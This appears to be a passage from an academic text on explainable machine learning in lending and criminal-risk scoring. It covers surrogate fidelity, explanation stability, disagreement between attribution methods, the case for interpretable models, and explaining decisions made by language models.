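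The choice of counterfactual can also hide discrimination. A search for the easiest change may recommend a slightly higher income even when race weighed heavily in the decision. The applicant would then believe the outcome was under their control and would have less reason to contest it. A list of changes the applicant can make therefore doesn't replace an account of what counted against them.

Even a well-meaning lender has to guess what advice would help an applicant. To guess better, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information intrudes on their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender interferes with people's autonomy in order to support it. They acknowledge that people sometimes give up private information to gain more control over their lives, as when they hire a lawyer. But lawyers have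 a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, which lenders generally don't have toward applicants. With Budde and colleagues' short questionnaire, applicants reveal much less, since they can rule out a change without giving a reason.

Lenders could instead show a varied set of counterfactuals or let applicants test changes themselves. Credit Karma already offers such a simulator for credit scores. But applicants learn more about the model as they test more changes, so Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about gaming or trade secrets to resist. A firm that publishes its scoring formula, as the credit bureau SCHUFA now does, has less reason to object.

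Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty for lenders to give explanations that serve the applicant's best interests. They call for research on what people do after receiving such advice, starting with records of how earlier applicants went from a refusal to a loan. Because those records would follow the same people over time, they could show which recommended paths anyone has completed.

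## Checking an explanation against the system it describes

Anyone who can query a lender's system can check right away whether an explanation describes it correctly, whereas records of what applicants do after a refusal take years to collect. They can compare a surrogate model's predictions with the system's outputs, generate the explanation again to see whether it changes, or alter the features the explanation names and see whether the output changes.

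### Fidelity at the case and around it

A common measure of fidelity is the mean squared gap between the surrogate g and the black box b:

D(g, b) = average of (g(z) − b(z))² over a chosen set of files z

A gap of zero means a perfect match, but the result depends on which files the checker chooses. The five-query surrogate for the refused applicant predicts 0.4 for the applicant's own file, 0.9 for the two files the lender accepts, and −0.1 for the other two. The table compares its performance on three sets of files. The new files change income or debt by 3, and the lender refuses all of them.

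| Files | Mean squared gap | Same label as the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own file | 0.16 | 1 of 1 |
| The five files used to fit the surrogate | 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Four new files, closer to the applicant | 0.22 | 2 of 4 |

On the five fitted files, the surrogate gets every label right and reproduces 83 percent of the variation in the lender's answers. But the gap is four times as large for the applicant's own file, and half the labels on the new files are wrong. Good scores on files used to fit a surrogate are therefore weak evidence, and LORE's near-perfect fidelity had the same problem. Held-out samples, which are not used in the fitting, give a fairer test. Shrestha and colleagues scored each surrogate on 50,000 of them.

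A test on held-out samples can still miss a failure at the case being explained if most of the samples lie far from it. The overall gap is an average of the gaps in each region, weighted by the region's share of the samples. Burger's surrogates near a neural network's decision boundary failed in this way.

| Distance from the case | Share of samples | Mean squared gap | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
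| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The last column shows Burger's own measure, which compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor r:

TMS = 1 − D(g, b) / D(r, b)

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box exactly, 0 means it is no better than the reference, and a negative score means it is worse. Burger's reference ignores the features and always predicts the network's average output on the samples used for fitting. For the lender, that average is 0.4. The five-query surrogate has a skill of 0.83 on the fitted files, 0 on the applicant's own file and −0.39 on the four new files near the applicant, where always predicting 0.4 would have been more accurate.

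In Burger's experiment, the surrogate's probability for the exact cases being explained was off by 0.19 on average, so it could turn a probability near 0.5 into a fairly confident prediction. The experiment shows that a surrogate can fit well on average across a neighbourhood and still be wrong at the case it is meant to explain. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because all 50 cases lay on the decision boundary and the neighbourhood was wide.

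Burger ran two further experiments, on whether the samples are realistic and whether the explanation depends on how they are drawn, and kept the results separate from fidelity. The Adult census data show why. Shuffling the columns of a sample of real records moved the surrogate's coefficients about three times as far as drawing a new sample did, yet the gap on held-out records barely changed, from 0.0064 to 0.0066. With LIME's own sampler, the gap rose to 0.017. Almost none of its samples were physically impossible, so a check for impossible values alone would have missed the problem. Burger recommends reporting fidelity, sample validity and sensitivity to sampling separately, because any formula for combining them would depend on what the explanation is for.

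### Stability over runs and over similar people

Explaining the same case several times shows how much of the explanation is due to chance. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos average the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

cos(e, e′) = (e · e′) / (‖e‖ · ‖e′‖)

e and e′ are the lists of feature weights from two runs. Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their sizes. If the five queries for the refused applicant use steps of 10 instead of 6, the coefficients shrink from 1/12 to 1/20, but the similarity between the two explanations is still 1, the maximum. The measure is therefore adequate for an applicant who only wants to know which features matter, but not for one who relies on the values of the coefficients.

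Many people see only a short list of top features, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the top features from two runs. It uses the Jaccard distance, which the Pisa group used to compare rules. Two top-three lists that share two features contain four different features in all, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. In an example from the German credit data, a classifier refused an applicant with high confidence, but two runs of SHAP on that decision shared no top features, which gives a distance of 1. One run attributed the refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other to savings, checking account status and credit history.

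Measures of numerical distance can miss changes in ranking. If income and debt have weights of 0.21 and 0.20 in one run and 0.20 and 0.21 in the next, the weights have hardly moved, but a letter that gives only the main reason will cite debt instead of income. Comparing rankings can also exaggerate a change, since these two features were practically tied. To judge whether a change is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with the changes in rankings they randomised by known amounts.

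Redrawing the 100 background records that SHAP uses for comparison in each run generally caused more disagreement than retraining the classifier did on larger datasets, while retraining usually mattered more on smaller ones. Replacing the random records with cluster averages made the explanations more repeatable, but they could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. An explainer can therefore produce consistent results that are far from the values it is supposed to estimate. KernelSHAP's rankings were almost identical between runs in Patel's tests on the Adult data, but a bank can't assume that stability on one dataset carries over to another.

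Stability can also mean that similar people get similar explanations. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure that looks for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the case:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over cases x′ similar to x

A lower value means a more stable explanation. Suppose another applicant has an income of 28 and a debt of 10. With steps of 6, the lender refuses all five files, because the largest difference between income and debt is only 24. Both coefficients are therefore zero, so the explanation includes neither feature. The original applicant's income is only 2 higher, but that explanation includes both features, with coefficients of 1/12 and −1/12.

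A perfect stability score isn't always desirable. Adding a guarantor to a file should change the explanation, and a method that attributed every refusal to income would score perfectly even though its explanations would often be wrong.

### Changing the features said to matter

If an explanation correctly identifies a feature as important, changing that feature should change the output. Bodria and colleagues describe several tests built on this idea. A deletion test removes features in order of their stated importance and records how fast the output or the classifier's performance falls. An insertion test adds them back. A faithfulness score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the features' stated importance and the effect of removing them.

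SHAP compared the refused applicant with a person who has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, and gave income and debt −0.5 each and the guarantor 0. These attributions pass a check that replaces the applicant's values one at a time with the other person's. Changing the income to 40 changes the decision, as does changing the debt to 5. Neither person has a guarantor, so replacing that value has no effect.

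The same test fails for the second lender, which requires an income of at least 35 and a debt of at most 8. Replacing either value alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither feature appears to matter, although together they account for the whole decision. Replacing features one after another is misleading for the first lender, because replacing income is enough to get the loan granted and replacing debt as well changes nothing. The feature replaced second looks unimportant only because of the order.

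Removing a feature can also produce unrealistic files, as LIME's sampling does. One remedy is to remove the feature from the training data and retrain the classifier. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a 2026 position paper, cites a 2019 benchmark of this kind in which many popular methods ranked features no better than chance. But the retrained classifier is a new system, and it can use correlated features in place of the missing one. An outsider who can only query the lender's classifier also can't retrain it.

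### When methods name different reasons

Without an agreed test, many data scientists run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one said the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

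Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. If one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

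One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. It used enough samples for the explanations to settle, so little of the disagreement between the methods comes from chance variation between runs. For a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk groups, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features, compared with 7 in the COMPAS data. For a news article classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. But on images, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95 percent of their top regions.

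These scores should be compared with what random lists would produce. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the methods' top five features out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The somewhat higher feature agreement they report for COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods identified the same reasons.

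In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input only 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23 percent of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, 7 used personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them and 2 suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is worrying, because an accurate explanation that points to race or to snow in the background may look wrong when the fault is in the classifier.

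Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only when the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity, with the same reference and the same kind of altered files. A slope and a share of a difference can rank features differently and both be correct. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, and then comparing how each method treats absent features.

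Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that an explanation is right either, because two methods can miss the same factor. For the refused applicant, the five-query surrogate and SHAP both give income and debt equal weight and the guarantor none, so the applicant would not learn from either that a guarantor would have secured the loan. *XALIGN* (2026), which compared three methods on the German credit data, treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust.

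*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) later kept the explanation method fixed and varied the classifier. It made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between classifiers that gave the same predictions. In 35.4 percent of them, the rank correlation between the classifiers' SHAP explanations was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In one example, two classifiers rate a defendant as high risk, but one does so mainly because of earlier convictions and the other mainly because of age. Each explanation may be faithful to its own classifier. A court or bank that chooses between equally accurate classifiers is therefore also choosing the reasons people receive.

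*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that part of this conflict is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose one classifier relies on yearly income and an equally good one relies on monthly income. A faithful ranking puts yearly income first for one classifier and monthly income first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. No ranking can be both faithful and stable if it must also place one of these features above the other. A bank can avoid the contradiction by reporting them as tied.

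### What an attribution cannot settle

An applicant who sees a negative number for income may conclude that a little more income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and similar methods cannot support this conclusion in general. Three invented scoring systems that use only income show why. The applicant's income is 30 and the reference person's is 40. Each score follows a straight line between the listed points.

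| Income | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 30 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40 (reference) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SHAP value of income | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

With a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the reference person's. Systems A and B give the same SHAP value, but a small raise would increase the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. Systems A and C behave identically near the applicant's income, yet their SHAP values have opposite signs. This is because the SHAP value depends on the score at the reference person's income of 40, which the applicant didn't ask about.

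The theorem extends this argument to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with the average output for the reference cases as the base value. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference to the case.

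The proof requires the feature to vary continuously around the case, with some of the reference cases outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires models flexible enough to behave in any way inside the neighbourhood and to bend in straight-line pieces outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. For any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, the proof takes a model with each and bends the models outside the neighbourhood until both have the same attribution, so anyone who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart.

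Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between the two behaviours:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed chances of correctly identifying each of the two behaviours, whatever the model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, and no test based on the attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

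This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real classifiers, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

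Several questions can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the attributions correctly show its direction. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. SHAP still divides the difference between the applicant and the reference as its formula specifies.

The most useful check for a person who can query the system is to test the change directly. The refused applicant needs one query to learn whether an income of 35 would be enough. Finding out whether any change within a range affects the output takes more queries. If a tenth of the range gives a different answer, 22 random queries have about a 90 percent chance of finding it, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for systems whose output can't change too steeply, a condition needed because queries could miss a steep change within a very narrow range. In their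 example, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to check whether a classifier responds to small changes in ten pixels. The number of queries rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so direct testing works best for a specific question.

### Explanations from the other side of a dispute

A system's owner who has an interest in the outcome can make post-hoc explanations misleading. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations carry little weight in a dispute even without outright deception. They contrast two cases. In the first, a company develops a skin cancer system for doctors, and both want the most informative explanation. In the second, a bank refuses an applicant and knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has reason to prefer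 one that is hard to challenge.

Bordt and colleagues' argument depends on there being many possible explanations for the same decision. A complicated classifier has no single true reason for a decision, and a bank can defend many choices of method, settings, comparison group and classifier. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of classifier. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated with one classifier also worked for another classifier that had reached the same decision. An applicant who objects to the bank's choice can't show that some other explanation is the correct one.

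Another test compared a classifier trained on real breast cancer diagnoses with one trained on random labels. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, although the first classifier was right 96 percent of the time and the second only 36 percent. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second classifier had learned nothing useful.

An examiner who could query the bank's system independently could check whether the bank's explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation would then be redundant, because the examiner could investigate the decisions directly. For example, an examiner who suspected discrimination could choose a set of applications to submit and compare the refusal rates of different groups. This test might resemble an explanation method, but the bank would no longer control what the examiner looked for.

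"Redundant" seems too strong a word for a counterfactual explanation. If the bank says that a debt of 5 would have been enough, it has committed itself to a specific claim that one query can confirm. An attribution makes no comparable claim about a single file. But a true counterfactual can still be selective, so the examiner would also have to look for options the bank left out.

Query access has limits too. Bordt and colleagues leave open which legally relevant properties it can establish. The examiner also has to check that the system answering the queries is the one that made the decisions, for instance by resubmitting past applications and comparing the results with the original decisions.

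An examiner who also had the source code and training data could retrain the system and see how its decisions depend on the bank's design choices. That would still not identify one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues also warn that an examiner may lack the staff and money to examine a system built by a large team.

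## Using a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one

An organisation that controls its own decision system can replace an opaque model with one that people can read, instead of explaining the opaque one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should do this whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life.

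### The argument

If a surrogate gave the same output as the black box in every case, a bank could use the surrogate instead and discard the black box. If the surrogate agrees with the black box in only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell from the explanation whether they are among them. Rudin concludes that nobody can fully trust such an explanation, or the black box behind it. The main reason left for keeping the black box is that it might predict better. Rudin's last premise is that it often doesn't, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features such as age, income or earlier arrests.

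The first two premises are strongest against surrogates for the whole system. "With a debt of 5, you would have received the loan" is exactly true of the invented lender, but it could not replace the lender's system because it covers only one applicant. Rudin also objects, as do Barocas and colleagues, that a lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant. Applicants who can see the whole rule can look for that change themselves.

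Rudin also has two practical arguments for readable models. COMPAS, the reoffending score, does not factor in how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not know they need to. They could see the omission in a readable model. Typing errors are also more likely in long questionnaires. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of those with three entries.

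### Three kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Rudin gives one for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
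4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar rates of correct and false alarms to COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that the list matches the best that machine learning can do. Rudin cites other studies in which complex and simple methods predicted reoffending about equally well. The list is also easy to criticise, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record purely because of his age and sex.

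A points score adds up small whole numbers. In Rudin's example, a prisoner gets one point for at least two earlier arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total s gives the risk of an arrest within three years:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a risk of 73.1 percent. A 45-year-old with the same record has zero points and a risk of 26.9 percent.

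An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values it reads from them:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(guarantor)

A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves are more flexible and can show, for example, a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

An additive model can reproduce the invented lender's rule exactly, provided no debt exceeds 95. The model takes the applicant's income, subtracts 200 if that income is below 20, subtracts the debt, and adds 100 if there is a guarantor. The lender grants the loan if the total is at least 25. The refused applicant scores 30 − 10 = 20. With a guarantor, anyone with an income of 20 or more passes whatever their debt, and anyone with a lower income fails.

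### How a computer finds a short rule list

CORELS, the algorithm behind the list of arrest rules, looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose the best list of two rules misclassifies 35 percent of records, the best list of three 33.5 percent and the best list of four 33 percent. Adding 0.01 per rule to these error rates gives totals of 0.37, 0.365 and 0.37, so CORELS chooses the list of three rules.

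Like the simplest Anchors search, older methods add one condition at a time. According to Rudin, they can end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS finds the best list and proves that no other has a lower total. Trying every list would take far too long, so it uses theorems that rule out many lists at once. For example, later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. So if the first rule misclassifies 37 percent of all records, every list that starts with it has a total of at least 0.38, and the search can skip them all. CORELS needed less than a minute for the Broward County data.

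Computers can find points scores in a similar way, by searching whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adding a penalty for each feature used. Additive models usually need a different method. According to *Compositional Function Networks* (2025), the explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves by gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections that each reduce the remaining error.

### What readability costs in accuracy

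In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as the black boxes on these data.

A much larger comparison had a similar result. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had already had a heart attack. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. The table shows four of their ten models. CatBoost combines many decision trees, and TabICL is a large neural network already trained on other tables.

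| Model | AUROC with all features | AUROC without two features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| EBM (additive) | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| CatBoost | 0.893 | 0.844 |
| TabICL | 0.893 | 0.844 |

The two features were a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both often follow a heart attack, so they reveal the answer. Removing them lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

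Readability helped the researchers understand a fault, but it wasn't essential for fixing it. With a single threshold for everyone, the share of heart attacks the EBM detected was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features accounted for much of the difference. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex cut the gap to 1.0 point. But using separate thresholds for men and women cut XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points, even though XGBoost is an opaque model made of decision trees.

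The additive model does fall behind when models are compared across many tasks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means a model should win ten times for every loss. After tuning, CatBoost scored 1,475 and the EBM 1,236, so CatBoost should win about 80 percent of the time. The EBM still beat a tuned random forest, which is also opaque and scored 1,150.

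Elo scores show how often a model wins but not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also compared each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 7.8 percent lower than CatBoost's and 15.0 percent lower than the EBM's. If the best method had an AUROC of 0.850, those averages would put CatBoost at 0.837 and the EBM at 0.824. That difference might matter to a bank with millions of customers, but it is smaller than the effect of the two misleading features in the heart attack survey.

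Pretrained networks have since widened the gap. Developers train them on large numbers of artificial tables, and the networks can then predict new cases from a bank's past records without further training. In the results that *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports for the same 51 datasets, versions of one such network took first and second place. The best method's error was 16.3 percent below that of tuned CatBoost, so boosted trees trail the leaders about as far as the EBM did a year earlier. Part of this change comes from having more methods in the comparison, which makes the best result on each dataset harder to match. But the lead does not depend on a single network. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an Elo score of 1,676 for its own network, which placed only 11th out of 99.

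*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) points out that tabular foundation models are opaque, but developers can make one part of them readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with weights that anyone can inspect. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88 percent, within 0.2 percent of TabICL's. A refused loan applicant could learn which earlier borrowers had the most weight in the decision, but not why the network rated them as similar.

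There is less evidence about small trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In classification, the EBM performed slightly better than the rest, and most of the others were hard to tell apart. Trees from an algorithm that searches for the best small tree were almost as accurate as ordinary decision trees and had far fewer branches. The study included no boosted trees or pretrained networks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing a small tree over one of these.

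### Why so many models are equally good

The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for data that has many almost equally good models, which together make up a large Rashomon set. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) traces the effect to noise, which here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants with a certain record repay their loans. Any model that uses only the record must give all 100 the same prediction, so it is wrong about at least 30 of them. A complex model may overfit by memorising which applicants defaulted, so an analyst who tests models on new records will turn to a simpler type.

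*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that within a simpler type of model, a larger share of the possible models performs nearly as well as the best one. If there are many good models, at least one of them is more likely to be simple enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that such a model must exist if, roughly, the set of good models is large and simple models can closely approximate complex ones. A bank can't assume that its data meet these conditions, but it can train a readable model and test how well it performs.

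*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that a simple model will probably lose accuracy if it has to imitate one particular complex model. A surrogate has to do this, because its job is to copy the black box, including its arbitrary quirks. A readable model trained on actual repayments only has to predict repayments, so it can be accurate even when a surrogate of the same size would have poor fidelity.

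When several models are equally accurate, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests choosing one with other good properties, such as fairness or a consistent response to each feature. The choice can also affect individuals. In the heart attack study, the models were nearly equally accurate, but the EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models and only 0.83 with those of the pretrained networks. Some of that difference may come from the scale of the probabilities, since the networks were the only models without extra weight on the rarer class. If the models also rank people differently, some people would get a different result only because of the developer's choice of model.

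Rudin also argues that neural networks can't make much difference on noisy problems. The heart attack survey supports this, but the TabArena results show it isn't true of tables in general. Some of TabArena's 51 tables may contain little noise, and others may contain patterns that today's readable models miss.

### Three replies

One reply is that the person who needs an explanation usually can't replace the system. A refused applicant can't make the lender adopt a rule list, and a rule list that an outsider trains on repayment records wouldn't explain why this lender said no. Rudin accepts that secrecy is a separate obstacle. The documentation suggests that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, but a company that sells predictions has little reason to give its formula away. Rudin is therefore addressing those who build, buy or regulate such systems. A defendant can only question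 a COMPAS score, but a court can stop paying for COMPAS and use a free rule list.

Another reply concerns images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels would explain nothing and proposes a different kind of readable model, the prototype network, which learns typical parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. It compares a new photograph with these parts and chooses the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two throats but not whether it matched them by colour or shape.

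Rudin also concedes that post-hoc explanations can find faults in image classifiers. One chest X-ray network had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin writes that either a readable model or an explanation of the opaque one would have exposed this reliance.

A third reply is that a model made of readable parts can still be too much to take in. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and notes that they are harder to follow when there are more than two classes. The EBM for heart attacks had 37 features, each with its own curve, plus terms for pairs of features. Rudin suggests that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Even the additive version of the invented lender, which has just three curves, requires a reader to do some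 arithmetic to see that debt stops mattering once there is a guarantor.

The label "readable" can be applied broadly. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* counts boosted trees as interpretable if they respond to each feature in a consistent direction, even though such a model may contain hundreds of trees. That constraint guarantees that a higher income never hurts an applicant, but it doesn't let anyone work out the decision by hand.

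Rudin answers that the decisions of a long model can still have short explanations. A bank could refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having four or more bad debts. A refused applicant would need to see only one condition that applied, and it would be an actual reason for the refusal, not an approximation. But applicants who meet several conditions would have to fix all of them to get the loan, so fixing the one they were shown might not reverse the refusal.

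### Which decisions each side covers

Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for lenders, courts and public bodies that choose their own system and predict uncertain outcomes from a table of meaningful features. They can start with a simple model, move to an additive one, and measure what each step towards complexity gains, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends. The case for post-hoc explanation is strongest for outsiders who can only query a system, and for images and text. It also applies to tabular data when an opaque model is clearly more accurate and mistakes do serious harm. A hospital might reasonably prefer a network that misses fewer heart attacks, even if doctors can't follow its calculations.

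Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Regulators would have to decide how close counts as equal, and someone would have to look for the readable model. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank, for example, would then have to try at least one readable model, and its customers could see how much accuracy it gained by using a system they can't read.

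## Explaining decisions made by language models

Points scores and rule lists need cases described by a table of features. Job applications and letters to a lender are text, and an organisation may screen them with a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text and replies in words. Many organisations rent such a model from another company and use it through an interface that only accepts and returns text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, point out that closed interfaces rule out methods that need the model's gradients, and a text-only interface also hides the probabilities behind the model's answers.

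Suppose the invented lender replaces its rule with a language model and asks applicants for a letter. The refused applicant writes, "I earn 30,000 a year. I owe 10,000. I have never missed a payment." The input no longer has a fixed list of features, so whoever explains the refusal has to choose whether to vary words, sentences or ideas such as income.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the decision on the same letter may also change from one run to the next. Suppose the model grants the loan in 40 of 100 runs with the original letter and in 50 of 100 after an edit. Even if the edit had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 400 runs of each letter, a gap of at least 10 percentage points would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some interfaces let the explainer switch off most of the randomness, but if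 the lender leaves it on, the explainer is studying a different system from the one the lender uses.

Every run of a language model costs money, and LIME may need to run it on thousands of altered copies of the input to explain one decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) planned 1,490,400 requests to find out how five models respond to signs of gender and ethnicity in 2,484 résumés.

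### Deleting words and filling the gaps

LIME alters a text by deleting words. If the last sentence of the letter is "I have never missed a payment", deleting "payment" leaves a fragment, and deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence that means the opposite. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers learn from natural text, so their answers to fragments such as "movie bad" are unreliable. The problem is worst for a classifier that judges grammar, because deleting a word often creates a new grammatical mistake.

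Their remedy is to have a second language model fill the gaps. It keeps some words unchanged and replaces the others. The aim is to preserve the classifier's answer in half of the new texts and change it in the other half. They then fit a linear surrogate to the results, as in LIME. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a second model paraphrase freely, so tone, grammar and vocabulary may all change at once, making it hard to isolate the effect of one word.

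Mihaila and colleagues scored each method by how highly it ranked the words that human readers had marked as important. A score of 0.5 is no better than a random order. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.510, LLiMe 0.439 and LIME-LLM 0.681. On grammar, they scored 0.255, 0.391 and 0.598 respectively. These scores measure agreement with people, not how faithfully a method explains the classifier. LIME once exposed a classifier that recognised posts about atheism by the word "Posting". Few readers would have marked that word, so LIME would have scored lower on this test for finding it. The test also covered only 150 texts, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly.

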